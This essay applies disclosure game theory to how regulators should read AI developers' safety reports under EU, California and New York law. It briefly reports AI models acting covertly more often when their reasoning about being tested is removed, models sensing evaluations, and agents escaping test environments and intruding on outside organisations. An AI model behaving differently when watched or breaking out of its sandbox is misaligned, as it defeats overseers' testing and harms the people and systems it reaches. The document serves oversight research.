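# How Regulators Should Read AI Developers' Safety Reports When Some Developers Are Candid and Others Strategic

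## What does a regulator learn from a developer's own safety report?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and tell governments and the public some of what they find. Regulators depend on these reports because the company that trained a new model holds most of the evidence about it. The company has a reason to make that evidence look good, since a model that seems safe will usually face lighter restrictions. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers or managers and investors. Their theories give fairly definite predictions about how much an interested party will reveal and how its audience should interpret what it leaves out.

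### Evaluations and reports

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers may give the model a hacking task and score the result, or create a situation where deceiving users would help it finish a job and count how often it deceives them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the experiment. When the researchers deleted the passages where o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider who could only send prompts and read replies could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning.

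A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its intended uses and evaluation results. Cards do contain unflattering findings. Apollo Research notes that those for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all report that the model speculated during evaluations about being in a test, which makes its good behaviour there less reassuring. For its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic also probed the model's internal activity for awareness of testing that the model did not express in its written text. It found a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. If another company's card has no such figure, a regulator cannot tell whether the company left out an unfavourable result or never looked for one.

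The developer chooses the tests, runs them, keeps the logs and knows which earlier versions of the model it abandoned and why. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "information deficit between industry and government" and list what could reduce it: details of training runs, results of internal and external tests, near misses, and failures of a company's own safeguards. They point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies for themselves. AI regulators have mostly had to ask developers for access. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Britain's AI Security Institute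 had tested Mythos directly.

### What the law requires

Of the three main regimes, the European Union's goes furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, lists four duties under Article 55(1): evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate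 compliance by other means and still report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. Under the Code (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. It then sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, counts among the Code's most notable commitments. The report's level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives. The report contains much more than a summary, but it is the developer's own account of an assessment it designed, and it does not list every test the company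 ran.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models; others concerned copyright and training data. Under Article 91 each request must identify the information the Commission wants and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. Developers therefore risk a fine for leaving things out, but only from their answers to questions the Commission has thought to ask.

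Regulators have found it hard to know what to ask. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had intruded on three organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August requests. She said that three days earlier the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models that caused them and what each company had since changed. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias, she added that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had sometimes learnt of cases from the press. She also thought that the companies were sometimes unaware of what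 their own agents were doing, so some gaps in the reports may reflect ignorance rather than concealment.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had questioned Anthropic and OpenAI but had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission approached the companies in October and might open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

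California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its fuller duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By the time it releases such a model, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its own safety framework, of their results, and of how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

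California thus requires developers to summarize only the assessments that belong to their own frameworks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes if it keeps the full text for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, although a loss of control by itself counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

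New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. If New York follows the Californian pattern, developers would again have to provide summaries, but the Department has broad power to make rules and may ask for more.

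### Lying, omitting and never testing

None of these laws automatically gives the regulator every result. A made-up case shows what can go missing and how. Suppose a standard test places a model in a sealed computing environment 100 times and counts the escapes. Four developers have equally unsafe models, each of which would escape 30 times.

Alder runs the test, gets 30 escapes, and reports 30. Birch also gets 30 but lies and reports 3. Cedar gets 30 and omits the result from a long report in which every sentence may be true. Dogwood does not run the test, and its report doesn't mention escapes either. The regulator therefore can't distinguish Cedar from Dogwood by what their reports say about escapes, although Cedar knows that its model is dangerous and Dogwood does not.

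The laws affect these companies differently. California's ban on false statements clearly covers Birch, and it might cover Cedar if the report as a whole misleads. Otherwise, Cedar breaks the law only if the test was part of an assessment under its own framework, because those are the assessments it must summarise. Dogwood's position in California depends largely on whether the framework it wrote called for the test. In the EU, the duty to evaluate puts some pressure on Dogwood, and Cedar could be fined if it answered a formal request for information incompletely. It remains an open question whether an audit could catch Cedar unless the auditor happened to ask the right question.

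Alder is a *candid developer*, which reports every result it has. Cedar is a *strategic developer*, which reports a result only when doing so improves the regulator's view of the developer. A strategic developer doesn't necessarily lie. If Cedar's model had escaped zero times, Cedar would have published that figure, and its report would have looked just like a candid developer's.

### Talk, proof and the running example

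Economists describe such cases as a game between a *sender* (here the developer), who knows something, and a *receiver* (here the regulator), who does not know it and must act. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies.

*Cheap talk* is a claim that the sender can make without effort or penalty, whether or not it is true. Suppose that regulators relaxed their restrictions for any developer who wrote "our model is safe". Developers with dangerous models would then write it as readily as the others, so the sentence would carry no information, and a regulator who understood this would ignore it. The belief that the sentence signals safety cannot be part of an equilibrium, because it leads developers to act in ways that make it false. Talk can convey information when what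 the sender wants depends on the facts. But a developer who wants to look safe wants this whatever the test showed, and in that setting information cannot credibly pass without evidence, as Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) point out in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*.

A *provable claim* is one backed by evidence that the sender could not present if the claim were false. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, someone who can play the piano can prove it by performing a classical sonata, because nobody else could. Someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also bang on the keys. This is awkward for AI safety, where many of the claims developers most want to make are about what a model cannot do.

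*Verifiable-disclosure models* are games in which the sender may withhold evidence but cannot forge it, and the receiver acts on what it sees. The assumption that evidence cannot be forged rules out Birch. Cedar remains possible, and so does Dogwood in versions where some senders have no evidence to show. The assumption is strong for safety tests, but it isolates the problem of omission, which the duties to summarise leave largely unresolved.

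Most of the argument can be made with one small model of this type. An AI system has a true safety level *v*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The regulator estimates *v* and sets its restrictions to match, heavy for an estimate near 0 and light for one near 1. The regulator's loss is the square of the difference between its estimate and *v*, so large errors in either direction are much worse than small ones. Every developer wants the estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the true value of *v*.

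With this loss, the regulator does best to set its estimate equal to the average of *v* over the cases that remain possible given what it has seen. The reason is that the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = variance of *v* + (estimate − average of *v*)²

The regulator minimizes its expected loss by choosing the average of the possible values of *v* as its estimate, which leaves only the variance. Before any report arrives, the average is 0.5 and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If a developer proves that *v* is at least 0.6, the possible values run from 0.6 to 1, so the estimate rises to 0.8 and the expected loss falls to about 0.013. If a developer proves that *v* is exactly 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 and the loss is zero. This proof helps the regulator but can hurt the developer, which might have received a higher estimate by staying silent.

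How much higher depends on three quantities. The *tested share*, *q*, is the probability that a developer has a test result, which in this example reveals *v* exactly and lets the developer prove it. The *candid share*, *c*, is the fraction of developers who are candid. The *reading of silence*, *a*, is the safety level the regulator infers when a developer reports no result. If silence came only from developers like Dogwood, and whether they test were unrelated to how safe their models are, *a* would be 0.5, the same as with no report. If silence came only from developers like Cedar who were hiding results below 0.5, *a* would be 0.25. The regulator can't tell these two kinds of silence apart, and a strategic developer decides what to hide by comparing its result with *a*, so the regulator has to work out *a* and the reasons for silence together.

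## Would developers reveal everything if every claim could be proven?

Suppose that every developer has a test result, the regulator knows this, and every developer is strategic. In the notation above, *q* is 1 and *c* is 0. In this model, every developer reveals its result except perhaps the one with the worst result, which the regulator can infer from its silence. This happens even though disclosure is voluntary and half the developers have below-average results.

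This result is known as unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) established it for sellers who know more than their buyers. Milgrom also gave the example of a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

### From the safest developer down

Suppose a developer's safety level *v* can be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each equally common. If everyone stayed silent, the regulator would estimate 0.5 for all of them, so the developers at 0.7 and 0.9 would do better by proving their levels. The remaining silent developers would then average 0.3, so the one at 0.5 would also disclose. That would lower the average to 0.2, and the developer at 0.3 would disclose too. Only the developer at 0.1 would stay silent, and the regulator would correctly estimate its level as 0.1.

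Each developer reports only once, so developers don't really leave in rounds like this. The proof instead shows that no equilibrium can have any other outcome. It follows the version in the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, in which developers can make any true claim about their level, however vague.

1. Take any equilibrium and look at the developer at 0.9. It can always prove its level and get an estimate of 0.9, so its equilibrium report must earn at least that. No estimate can be above 0.9, so it gets exactly 0.9.
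2. No less safe developer can be sending the same report. If one were, the regulator's estimate on seeing the report would be an average of 0.9 and something lower, which is less than 0.9.
3. The regulator therefore knows that the report from the developer at 0.7 does not come from one at 0.9, and its estimate is at most 0.7. But this developer can guarantee itself 0.7 by proving its level. It gets exactly 0.7, and again nobody below it can be sending the same report.
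4. The same reasoning applies at 0.5 and then at 0.3. By then the developer at 0.1 has nobody left to hide among.

Milgrom's own proof doesn't rely on a "next safest" developer, so it still works when *v* can be anything from 0 to 1 and no such developer exists. No developer ends up with an estimate below its true *v*, because it could have proven *v* instead. The regulator's estimates must also be right on average, so they average 0.5 across all developers, as *v* does. If some estimates were above the developer's true *v* and none were below, they would average more than 0.5. So every estimate equals the developer's true *v*, and the regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 to zero.

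### Assuming the worst

Grossman illustrates the buyer's reasoning with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

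A regulator with what economists call *skeptical beliefs* assumes the lowest safety level at which a developer could have sent a given report. If a developer proves only that its model escaped in fewer than 10 of 100 runs, the regulator assumes that it escaped in 9.

In equilibrium, a skeptical regulator is correct to assume that a developer's safety level is the lowest one consistent with its report. The developer does best by ruling out every level below its own. It cannot rule out its own level, since evidence is never false, and it gains nothing by ruling out higher ones. The lowest level that remains is therefore its true level. Safe developers lose nothing from the regulator's suspicion because they can always prove how safe they are.

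The regulator can reason this way without any history with the developer. Grossman stresses that his buyers have never dealt with the seller and work out what silence means from the seller's motives alone. That would be useful for AI, where each new model may differ a good deal from the last.

Grossman also asked whether a law requiring disclosure adds anything to a law against lying. He showed that it does not when disclosure is free and buyers can check every claim. Under those conditions, California's ban on false statements would make its duty to publish summaries redundant. Whether this applies to AI depends on how closely AI reporting meets the theorem's conditions.

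### The conditions behind the result

Unraveling requires the regulator to know that the developer holds the evidence. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI regulator can rarely do that. The AI Office knows that signatories of the EU's Code have some results, but it may not know whether these include an escape test. If a developer may never have run the test, its silence could be innocent, so unraveling stops before the developers with the worst results disclose them.

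Developers must also have the right kind of proof. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, full revelation is the only possible outcome if and only if each developer can prove some claim that no developer with a less safe model could prove. A developer whose model has a safety level of 0.6 must be able to prove that the model is at least that safe, but does not have to prove that it is no safer.

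A more practical condition for full disclosure is that the regulator can take in everything it receives. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only *k* of a seller's *N* results, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the best *k* and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose that a model's safety is the average of five independent test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the regulator has time for only two. The developer shows its best two, 0.9 and 0.7. The other three must be below 0.7, so their expected average is 0.35 and the right estimate of the model's safety is 0.53. A regulator who took the two scores as typical would estimate 0.8. Even the right estimate is only an average over what the three missing scores might be, so a regulator who interprets a short summary perfectly can still be far off about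 a particular model.

The argument for full disclosure also assumes that developers gain by showing what they have. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues (2024) show that when revealing everything never benefits the sender, almost any pattern of disclosure can be an equilibrium, including complete silence. For example, a buyer gains nothing by proving how much she would pay for something if the seller then charges her exactly that. Most safety results are different, because a developer with a good result wants the regulator to see it. But the problem could arise with evidence about safeguards. If the regulator always demanded the most expensive safeguards a developer could afford, no developer would volunteer proof that it could afford more.

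Finally, any improvement in the regulator's estimate must lead to a better response for the developer. It does in the main example, because the regulator adjusts its restrictions to every change in its estimate. Many real decisions are much coarser, so a small improvement may not affect them.

### When the regulator can only allow or block

Suppose the regulator allows any model whose estimated level is at least 0.4 and blocks the rest. A developer can either prove its exact level or say nothing. If every developer says nothing, the estimate is 0.5 and the regulator allows every model. Even a developer that could prove a level of 0.95 would gain nothing by doing so, because its model is already allowed. Universal silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the 40% of models below 0.4 reach the market.

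Suppose that allowing a model of level *v* is worth *v* − 0.4 to the public, so that it does good if the model is above the bar of 0.4 and harm if it is below. If the regulator knew every model's level, it would allow only those above the bar, and the average gain per developer would be 0.18. If every developer stays silent, the average gain is 0.1, a loss of 0.08.

There is also an equilibrium in which the evidence is fully used. If developers expect the regulator to block silent models, every developer with a model above 0.4 discloses. The silent models then average 0.2, so the regulator is right to block them. The same bar and evidence can produce two very different outcomes, depending on what everyone expects to happen to a developer that discloses nothing.

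With a bar of 0.6, developers can no longer all pass by staying silent, because the regulator would estimate their level at 0.5. Every developer above 0.6 proves its level and passes. The others average 0.3, and the regulator blocks them whether or not they speak.

This assumes developers must prove an exact level or nothing. If they can make vaguer true claims, some of the problem comes back. Suppose every developer from 0.2 upward proves only that its model is "at least 0.2". These models average 0.6, which just meets the bar, so the regulator allows all of them even though half are below it. A developer at 0.9 could prove much more but would gain nothing by it.

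*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives two conditions that identify such equilibria when the regulator chooses from a finite set of actions. Each developer must do at least as well as it would by revealing its exact level, and each action the regulator takes must be the best one given the average of the models to which it applies. If developers at the same level always receive the same action, any outcome that meets both conditions is an equilibrium. The paper also shows that with two actions and a continuous range of levels, the developer can do as well in equilibrium as it could by committing in advance to a disclosure policy. In that equilibrium, with a bar of 0.6, 80% of models get through, although only 40% meet the bar individually.

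Adding a middle option does not necessarily solve this. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three actions, in which a buyer chooses nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. An AI regulator could similarly block a model, allow a restricted release if it estimates the model's level to be at least 0.5, or allow a full release if its estimate is at least 0.75. Suppose a restricted release is worth half as much to the developer as a full one. If the regulator knew every model's level, it would block half the models and give a quarter of them a full release. In the equilibrium that developers like best, it blocks only a quarter and gives 37.5% a full release. Some of the fully released models have levels between 0.25 and about 0.31. Their developers make the same claim as developers of models above about 0.69, which is that the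 model's level is in one of those two ranges.

I doubt a regulator would accept a claim that odd, but it would have good reason to watch for ordinary vagueness. Shishkin and colleagues point out that the equilibria receivers prefer involve full revelation, and that voluntary disclosure can leave the receiver much worse off when it lets many bad cases pass with the good ones. So a duty to disclose can matter here even when every claim is provable, although Grossman concluded that it doesn't when a buyer can adjust the price.

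A regulator that allows models by default, unless it sees evidence of danger, encourages the silent equilibrium, at least when the average model would pass. It does better to judge each report by the least safe model consistent with it. Under this rule, a developer that stays silent fails, and so does one that proves only "at least 0.2" when the bar is 0.6. Once developers expect the rule, it is self-sustaining, because those that fail to prove they are above the bar really are below it. Current law mostly allows release by default. For example, a large developer in California can release its model once it has published the required summaries, without waiting for anyone to approve them.

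### Secrets, hazards and other costs

Developers may have legitimate reasons for withholding a good result. A convincing account of a safety test might reveal how the company trains its models. Evidence that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen might include the testers' questions, some of which could be dangerous to publish. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows. Trade secrets fit this definition better than hazardous details do, since much of the harm from publishing hazardous details would fall on the public.

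The standard model of such costs comes from Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Let disclosure cost every developer the same amount *k*, measured on the same scale as the regulator's estimate. A developer with level *v* gets *v* − *k* if it discloses and *a*, the reading of silence, if it does not. There is some threshold *t* at which a developer is indifferent, and all those below it stay silent. Their average is *t*/2, so

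*t* − *k* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*k* and *a* = *k*.

| Cost of disclosure, *k* | Developers that stay silent | Reading of silence, *a* | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | those below 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | those below 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 or more | all | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A disclosure cost makes silence harder to interpret. Zhu explains in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that withheld information may be bad news or good news that was not worth the cost of disclosing. When *k* is 0.3, a developer whose model has a safety level of 0.55 says nothing, although the model is safer than average, and the regulator treats its safety level as 0.3.

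The table also suggests why confidential reporting helps. A developer that sends its evidence only to the AI Office, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, gives away less than one that publishes it. If this cut the cost from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of silent developers would fall from 60% to 20%. Getting more information from other sources is less dependable. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik et al., 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, additional senders or better outside information can leave the receiver worse off, because senders may reveal less in response.

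However, costs do not always prevent unraveling. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues (2026) let the cost vary between senders and depend on what they know. They prove that full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender would reveal, with the worst possible value set at zero. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this test because developers with levels below 0.1 would pay more to disclose than they gained. A cost equal to a quarter of *v* passes because every developer keeps three quarters of its level by disclosing and gets zero by staying silent. In this example, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

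If the cost is 60% of *v*, the condition still holds, but there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody discloses. In that equilibrium, a developer that stays silent earns 0.5, while even the safest developer would keep only 0.4 after proving its level. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that full disclosure is then fragile. Developers could propose that the regulator read silence as 0.5. All of them would gain from this, and the reading would be correct if they all stayed silent. More generally, Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure does not survive such a proposal whenever an equilibrium with some withholding exists. A regulator can therefore use their condition to determine when full disclosure is possible, but not to predict whether it will happen.

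Disclosure also depends on how bad results can get. In the main example no result can be worse than 0, which limits how badly the regulator can read silence. Bertomeu and colleagues also consider a Laplace distribution, which has no lower limit and a fairly thick tail of very bad outcomes. Below its center, the average of all results worse than a given one is exactly 1 lower than that result. A developer undecided about staying silent would therefore gain 1 by disclosing, before costs. If disclosure costs less than 1, there is no equilibrium in which developers withhold results. If some AI models could be catastrophically unsafe, moderate costs might be a poor excuse for silence.

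To see how much disclosure costs vary, Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies, some of which had issued earnings forecasts. If the cost were always the same, the model would predict no forecasts below a certain threshold, but companies often forecast bad news. The estimated cost averaged 1.8 and had a standard deviation of 4.0, in units of the standard deviation of actual earnings. This spread is so large that, in the fitted model, disclosure benefits about a third of companies. The estimates assume that costs are unrelated to the news itself, and the data cannot determine the costs without this assumption. They also show only that something besides the news influences disclosure, not that it is a trade secret. In such data, a candid developer would look like a company that benefits greatly from disclosing.

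When disclosure costs vary and the regulator cannot observe them, even developers that could disclose for free may withhold. Suppose that disclosure costs half the developers 0.3 and the other half nothing, whatever their safety level. If it were free for everyone, all of them would disclose. In the mixed population, the regulator assigns silent developers a safety level of about 0.21. Developers with real secrets, who bear the cost, withhold anything below 0.51. Those without secrets withhold anything below 0.21, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the first group. California's allowance for redacting trade secrets could let developers hide poor results in a similar way. Bertomeu and colleagues also treat a developer that never ran the test as one with an infinite disclosure cost.

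## How should silence be read when some developers are candid?

Cedar can hide its bad result because Dogwood, which never ran the test, usually can't prove that it has no result. Dogwood can show the regulator the logs of the tests it ran, but it can't show that there were no others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty about whether someone has information to explain why managers withhold news that contains no trade secrets. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected his analysis. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, economists now use Dye's model more than any other when they don't assume that senders can prove everything.

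### Hiding among the untested

Dye's model adds to the running example only the assumption that the tested share, *q*, is below 1 and the same at every safety level. Suppose for now that every developer is strategic and *q* is 0.75, so a quarter of developers have no test result.

If the regulator starts by reading silence as 0.5, the average for untested models, every developer with a result below 0.5 hides it. The silent group then consists of the 25% of developers that are untested, whose models average 0.5, and the 37.5% that are hiding results, whose models average 0.25. Together they average 0.35. If the regulator lowers its reading to 0.35, developers with results between 0.35 and 0.5 benefit from publishing them. Those still silent average just under 0.334, and further corrections bring the figure to one third. No developer then gains by changing what it does, and the regulator's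 reading is correct.

Unraveling still happens from the top, but it stops at one third instead of continuing to the bottom. The general condition for the reading of silence is

*a* = E[*v* | untested, or strategic with *v* at most *a*]

where E stands for the average of *v* over the developers described after the bar. The unknown *a* appears on both sides because it determines who hides, and who hides determines the average.

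This equation always has exactly one solution. Suppose that developers hide every result below some cutoff, and the regulator knows the cutoff. In the example, the silent models average 0.35 with a cutoff of 0.2, one third with a cutoff of one third, 0.35 again with a cutoff of 0.5, and 0.5 if everybody hides everything. Raising the cutoff slightly adds models at the cutoff to the silent group, which lowers the group's average if they are below it and raises it if they are above it. The average therefore falls until it meets the cutoff and rises after that, so the two can meet only once. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove that there is only one solution and show that this can fail when disclosure is costly.

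The regulator thus avoids the multiple equilibria of the allow-or-block case. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) point out in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that the solution is also the lowest valuation any cutoff could produce. So when strategic developers choose what to hide purely in their own interest, the regulator ends up with the harshest correct reading of silence.

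Bad news from another source can lead a developer to publish a result it had hidden. Suppose a developer is hiding a result of 0.25 while the regulator reads silence as 0.33. An incident then convinces the regulator that this model's safety level cannot be above 0.6. Repeating the calculation on a scale that ends at 0.6 lowers the reading of silence to 0.2, so the developer now gains by publishing its 0.25. If the test took place before the incident, publishing the result also shows that the developer had been withholding it. Jung and Kwon draw the same inference about managers who reveal that things are not as bad as feared after investors learn of bad news.

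### Adding candid developers

Now let a share *c* of developers be candid, and suppose that candor is unrelated both to safety and to whether a developer has a result. Candid developers are silent only when they have no result, so the silent group has two parts:

- The untested make up 1 − *q* of all developers, and their models average ½. Some of them are candid.
- The concealers are strategic developers with a result of at most *a*. A share *q*(1 − *c*) of all developers is both tested and strategic. Call this share *k*. A fraction *a* of these developers has a result that low, so concealers make up *ka* of all developers, and their models average *a*/2.

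The reading of silence is the average over both parts:

*a* = [(1 − *q*)·½ + *ka*·*a*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *ka*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

*k*·*a*²/2 + (1 − *q*)*a* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0

Its positive solution is

*a* = [√((1 − *q*)² + *k*(1 − *q*)) − (1 − *q*)] / *k*

For example, if *q* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.5, then *k* is 0.375. The square root is 0.395, and subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.375 gives *a* = 0.387. When every developer is candid, *k* is zero and the quadratic reduces to *a* = ½.

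The following figures are arithmetic from this formula with *q* at 0.75. They are not measurements or published estimates.

| Candid share, *c* | Reading of silence, *a* | Share of all developers concealing | Chance that a silent developer is concealing | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 14.5% | 37% | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 6.6% | 21% | 0.026 |
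| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0.021 |

The loss with no reports would be 0.083, so even purely strategic developers tell the regulator a good deal. When every developer is candid, the remaining loss of 0.021 comes entirely from untested models.

The quadratic can also be written as

(1 − *q*)(½ − *a*) = *k*·*a*²/2

The left side is the total amount by which the regulator marks down untested developers, and the right side is the total amount by which it overrates developers that conceal results. These amounts are equal, so concealers gain at the expense of developers with nothing to hide, including some that would have published any result they had. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski interpret Jung and Kwon's original equation, which has no candid senders, as a similar balance.

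### The penalty on candor

As the share of candid developers rises from 0 to 0.8, strategic developers start to hide results between 0.33 and 0.44, which they used to publish, because the regulator has become less suspicious of silence. But there are far fewer strategic developers, so the share of all developers that hide results falls from 25% to 6.6%. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves, for much more complicated kinds of evidence, that a strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks the sender is more likely to be honest.

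Suppose Alder, the candid developer, and Cedar, the strategic one, both have models with a safety level of 0.2, and half of all developers are candid. Alder publishes its result, so the regulator estimates 0.2. The regulator estimates 0.39 for both Cedar, which says nothing, and Dogwood, which never ran the test. Alder would therefore face heavier restrictions than Cedar for an equally unsafe model, even though the regulator made no error in reasoning. The gap between the estimates for Alder and Cedar is 0.19 in this case. It would be 0.13 if no developers besides Alder were candid, and 0.24 if 80% of developers were.

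A candid developer receives an average estimate of 0.47 when the candid share *c* is 0.5, and a strategic one receives 0.53. These averages cover all the results a developer might get, including no result. When *c* is 0.8, the averages rise to 0.49 and 0.56. Both kinds of developer do better when more of the others are candid, but strategic developers gain more. Each developer would like its competitors to be candid while it keeps the option of hiding its own bad results. This is a reason to doubt that a high candid share would last without support from outside the model, such as fines or the moral convictions of a company's staff.

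Kartik and colleagues include such influences as a concealment cost, which can be punishment after discovery or simply discomfort at hiding something. A developer that would lose 0.2 by concealing publishes every result above *a* − 0.2. If the candid share is 0.5 and there are too few such developers to affect *a*, this developer publishes results down to about 0.19 and hides the rest. A developer publishes everything only if its concealment cost is at least *a*, the amount it would give up by publishing a result of 0. So a developer whose concealment cost is just high enough to make it publish everything when *a* is 0.33 would begin to hide its worst results if *a* rose to 0.44.

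The penalty can be starker when the regulator can only allow a model or block it. Suppose the bar is 0.4, and strategic developers publish any result above it and hide any below it. If the candid share is 0.5, silent models average 0.39 and the regulator blocks them all. If the candid share is 0.6, they average 0.403 and the regulator allows them all. Cedar's model now gets through and Alder's does not. At that share, 12% of all developers get a model below the bar through by hiding its result, and another 10% get one through untested. Allowing silent models is still the regulator's best decision, since many of the untested ones are safe, but a small rise in the candid share has let strategic developers benefit from hiding bad results.

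The option to hide results can change which AI models developers build. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model from their earlier work in which a manager secretly chooses between projects before learning how they turn out. Suppose a careful training method always gives a safety level of 0.4, while a riskier one gives 0.6 or 0 with equal chances, averaging 0.3. If the regulator expects every developer to be careful, it will assume a level of 0.4 when a developer stays silent.

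A strategic developer that cares only about this estimate then gains by secretly taking the risk. It has a 75% chance of having a result and a 37.5% chance of being able to prove 0.6. Otherwise it stays silent and gets 0.4, so it averages 0.475. A candid developer would average 0.325 with the risky method, so it stays with the careful one. In the general model, the option to conceal can reduce the expected value of the chosen project to about half that of the best available project, but never below half.

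### When unsafe developers are less often candid

The table assumes that developers with unsafe models are as likely to be candid as other developers. This seems optimistic, because a developer has the most to lose from being candid when its result is very bad. A company that takes safety seriously may also be more likely both to build a safe model and to report what it finds.

Suppose instead that a developer's chance of being candid equals its safety level. A developer at 0 is never candid, one at 1 always is, and the candid share is still 0.5 overall. Each concealer at level *v* gains *a* − *v*, and the chance that a developer at that level is strategic is now 1 − *v*. Adding up the gains over all levels below *a* gives

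(1 − *q*)(½ − *a*) = *q*(*a*²/2 − *a*³/6)

When *q* is 0.75, the reading of silence is 0.34. About 21% of all developers conceal a result, and there is a 46% chance that a silent developer is concealing one. These figures are much closer to those for a population with no candid developers (0.33, 25% and 50%) than to those for a population where half are candid regardless of safety (0.39, 14.5% and 37%).

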